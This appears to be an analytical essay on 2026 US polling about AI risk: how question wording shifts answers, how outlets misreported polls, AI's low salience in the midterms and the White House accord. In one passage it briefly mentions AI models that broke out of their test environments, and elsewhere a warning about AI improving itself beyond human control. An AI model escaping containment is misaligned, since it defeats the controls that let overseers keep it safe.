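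Some of these opinions hardly changed in September. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in its March poll. In May, 71% told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was lower, at 64%. The two pollsters may have worded or ordered their questions differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, but it gives no sign of a surge.

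### How wording changes the answer

Depending on the question, somewhere between a sixth and three-quarters of Americans are worried about extinction:

| Poll | What people had to judge | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
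| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | The same, but for "a technology" | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI as one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction, chosen from a list | 16% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in dates and samples, and The Argument polled only registered voters. But the order is roughly what the wording would suggest. "Could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make Quinnipiac's statement easier to agree with, and a threat to survival is not the same as extinction. At the low end, respondents who could pick only three dangers from a list of eleven had to leave out any others that concerned them.

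People may interpret "concerned" differently in polls about AI extinction. One person may answer "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, while another may think it very unlikely but give the same answer because the loss would be total. The pollster can't tell from the answer which of these the person meant.

YouGov's second poll in April 2023 asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes of the end of humanity, including AI. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. AI came fifth, at 46%. An alien invasion concerned 25%, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine. Some people apparently express concern about any catastrophe a pollster mentions, so the 46% for AI is best read alongside the 25% for an alien invasion.

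People were also less concerned about the end of the human race from any cause (43%) than about AI causing it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because AI is one of the possible causes. The AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers found the same inconsistency. A named danger is easier to picture, which seems to affect how both the public and specialists answer.

Question order mattered less. Critics had complained that YouGov's first poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. YouGov moved that material to the end, let respondents say that AI extinction was impossible, and got 46% again.

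YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. A bare version got 57% support, a version quoting the open letter's fears got 61%, and a version that added the critics' reply got 60%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with about 330 people per version, the poll could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points.

The answer options seem to matter more. Politico offered people a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continued development evidently prefer a slowdown when a poll offers it.

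### How polls became headlines

Writers can drop or change parts of a poll result, as they can with any other claim. The Politico poll is a good example because two outlets covered the same numbers within two days.

The Express Tribune, which had once misreported 42% of chief executives as 42 people, ran a much more accurate story from Anadolu, a Turkish news agency. The headline says that a majority "see risk AI could destroy humanity", which omits only the word "moderate". The text gives the categories, dates, sample and margin of error, but it rounds the three groups' total of 63% up to "about two-thirds".

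Two days later, Futurism published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Public First had asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it. Of the 63%, the largest group had called the risk moderate, which people can do without being terrified. Only 37% chose a stronger word. "Now" also implies a change, but the story cites no earlier poll.

Landymore's text is more accurate than his headline, as in many of the stories about Coxon. He gives the 63% as "about two thirds", reports the party figures and includes a result missing from the Anadolu story, that 22% saw a very small risk or none. He also garbles one result, writing that Harris voters were "70 percent likely" to see a moderate or higher risk, when 70% of them did.

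There is some evidence about how people feel about AI, and it doesn't support "terrified". In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April, 1,099 citizens chose from a list of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). The survey ended before the summer's incidents, and feelings may have hardened since.

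Android Central, a site about mobile phones, dropped the uncertainty from another poll in its 2025 article *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. YouGov had interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025 and asked how likely they found various futures. Such polls count "somewhat likely" as likely, which is much weaker than thinking something "will" happen. In the same survey, 61% found it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible if, for instance, someone expects people to use a limited AI to kill everyone. But many respondents probably just agreed with each statement as it came up.

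The Argument's own headline weakened one part of its result and exaggerated another. Voters had said that extinction was *likely*, but the headline used "could". It also used "don't care", although the magazine had found only that these voters had other issues in their top two.

Misreported polls may matter more than other distorted stories. In an availability cascade, people treat what others seem to believe as evidence, and a headline such as "most Americans think AI will destroy humanity" provides that evidence. Politicians also read such headlines, and they have a professional interest in what most voters think.

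### Worry without salience

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The magazine reported that 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as important, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI as important.

This allows a rough comparison that the magazine did not make. About 7% of voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity ranked it among their top two issues (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with 5 to 6% of other voters (about 4 of 73). So people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a leading political issue. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but the link would be weak however the numbers were rounded.

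Some people surely don't believe what they tell pollsters. But a voter could think extinction likely and still vote on the price of groceries, because they think it is decades away or that no candidate will do anything about it. The Argument's question, as reported, set no date, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

The warnings came eight weeks before the midterms, the elections that decide control of Congress, so anyone hoping for a jump in salience had a good chance to see one. The autumn polls don't show AI near the top:

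| Published | Poll | Leading issues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Pew Research Center | The economy |
| 29 October | Gallup | The economy, healthcare, the Iran war |
| 2 November | AP-NORC | The economy and living costs, well ahead of AI |
| 3 November | AP voter poll | The economy (about 40%), the state of democracy (about 30%) |

The first row comes from Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, the second from Saad, and the third from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The last comes from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which asked people who voted in the election for the single most important issue facing the country. About seven in ten gave one of two answers, which left about three in ten for AI and all other issues, including healthcare and the war.

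These polls don't rule out a rise. AI could have doubled from 6% to 12% on The Argument's measure and still be far below the top issues. Such an increase would be large for a new issue, and it could decide a close race.

Data centres were the part of the AI issue that did reach election campaigns. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. By November, EconoTimes was citing 72%. Here too the level depends on the pollster. Annenberg's survey, from about the same time as the March poll, found 49% opposed to new data centre construction in their area.

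A local council can refuse a data centre, but voters concerned about extinction have nothing comparable to vote against. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared the issue to abortion. He said polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans, which became clear only when it happened and opinion collapsed.

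There is less British evidence, but it is similar. In the week of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when AI's threat to humanity was front-page news, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs. YouGov has since published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but that worry may be mostly about work.

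### What politicians did

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

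In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a bill that would require a pause. Public support depends on how the question is worded. Politico's poll found 48% in favor of a pause, while Quinnipiac's found 30% in favor of a stop, so supporters and opponents of the bill could each accurately quote a poll that helps their case. Neither figure measures opinion on the bill's terms.

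Trump has argued against slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, but his voters are less sure. In the Politico poll, 44% of them preferred a pause and 40% preferred to continue, a difference that could be due to chance. Conservatives in the Engagious groups grudgingly accepted regulation, and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would face no limits if America restricted itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

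The accord is much weaker than what most Americans say they want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards, and 74% have little or no trust in the people who have now made voluntary promises. Outside auditors meet part of that demand. The commitments Reuters described don't address jobs, which AP-NORC's respondents considered about as important as human control.

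### Did the warnings cause the accord?

A frightening claim was followed by heavy coverage and then government action within three weeks, which is the order that SARF's ripple effects would produce. But other causes were also at work, and most had started earlier.

Anger about data centres, jobs and electricity bills was well established by the spring. Quinnipiac's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Staff at AI companies published an open letter in July, two months before Coxon resigned. The models that broke out of their test environments gave officials a security problem regardless of press coverage. By 15 September, according to a headline in The Express Tribune, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a standards body, which suggests the companies had their own reasons for wanting something like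 the accord. Investors and executives had meanwhile spent tens of millions of dollars to elect AI-friendly candidates in the midterms and lobby for light regulation.

Public opinion after the warnings can't have been the cause in any simple way, because Quinnipiac published its 86% figure the day after the signing. Politicians might have reacted to the Politico and CBS polls, or to the coverage itself, expecting that voters would care.

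The accord's commitments to safety teams and outside auditors address the fear that companies can't control what they build, but not electricity bills. If voters' anger over data centres had been the main pressure, one would expect commitments on power, water or planning. Their absence suggests that the safety warnings and the summer's incidents mattered more, though it can't separate their effects. It is equally consistent with companies choosing the commitments they found easiest to accept.

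The negotiations would provide better evidence. If drafts of the accord predate 8 September, Coxon's posts can at most have sped it up. If officials started work on it the following week, the posts or the executives' calls for a slowdown become much more likely causes, and records of which warnings officials cited to one another would help show which.

### Would accurate coverage lead to different demands?

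Pollsters who measure what people want seldom know what those people have read. The Quinnipiac figures don't show whether the 86% had seen Evan Hubinger's estimate reported correctly, seen the version with the wrong date, or seen no report of it.

The accuracy of coverage probably makes little difference to public support for safety standards. People in the Engagious groups supported six policies, including government testing and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. In the Oxford student's experiment, the article's tone had no clear effect on support for a regulator. When 86% of people already support a policy, few people are left to be persuaded by a more alarming story.

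Support for a pause may be different, because the frightening article had its largest effect there. A reader who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 has more reason to want an emergency measure than one who knows that the estimate covers ten years and that its author considers today's models low-risk. So errors in the date or the odds may affect how drastic a remedy people want, even if they don't affect whether people want rules at all.

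Leaving out the mechanism could change which remedy people choose. Hubinger was worried about AI that improves itself beyond human control. When a story doesn't explain this, readers imagine the danger for themselves, and Quinnipiac's results suggest that more of them will think of people using AI as a weapon. Those readers would sensibly want limits on who can use powerful models, while someone who had read the original claim would want limits on how companies build them.

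An experiment could test these ideas by randomly assigning people to read an accurate story about Hubinger's claim, a version with the exaggerations found in real headlines, a softened version like the Associated Press story, or nothing. The softened version is needed to separate the effect of inaccuracy from the effect of alarm. Participants would then rank AI against other issues, choose between competing remedies, and get a chance to write to their representative. A few weeks later, researchers would ask them again which issues are most important, before mentioning AI.

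Such an experiment has to be large. If half the readers of the accurate story support a pause, researchers would need about 1,570 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions, and about 4,360 to detect a three-point difference. Differences between two versions of one story are likely to be small, so planning for the larger number is safer. That means more than 17,000 people for the four groups.

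Surveys that return to the same people could show what happened outside the laboratory. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. A third round could ask which stories about the September warnings people remembered and where they had read them. Researchers could then compare each person's views before and after the warnings, and check the named stories against the original posts. Because people choose their own news, differences between readers of different outlets wouldn't prove that the stories caused them. But changes in the same person would be better evidence than differences between two separate samples.

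Existing polls can be used to measure salience. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In early October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,381 registered voters an open question about the most important issue. Neither question mentions AI. If the share naming AI rose in September and fell again by the end of the year, while support for safety standards stayed near 86%, that would suggest the warnings briefly drew attention to AI but that demand for safety standards already existed.
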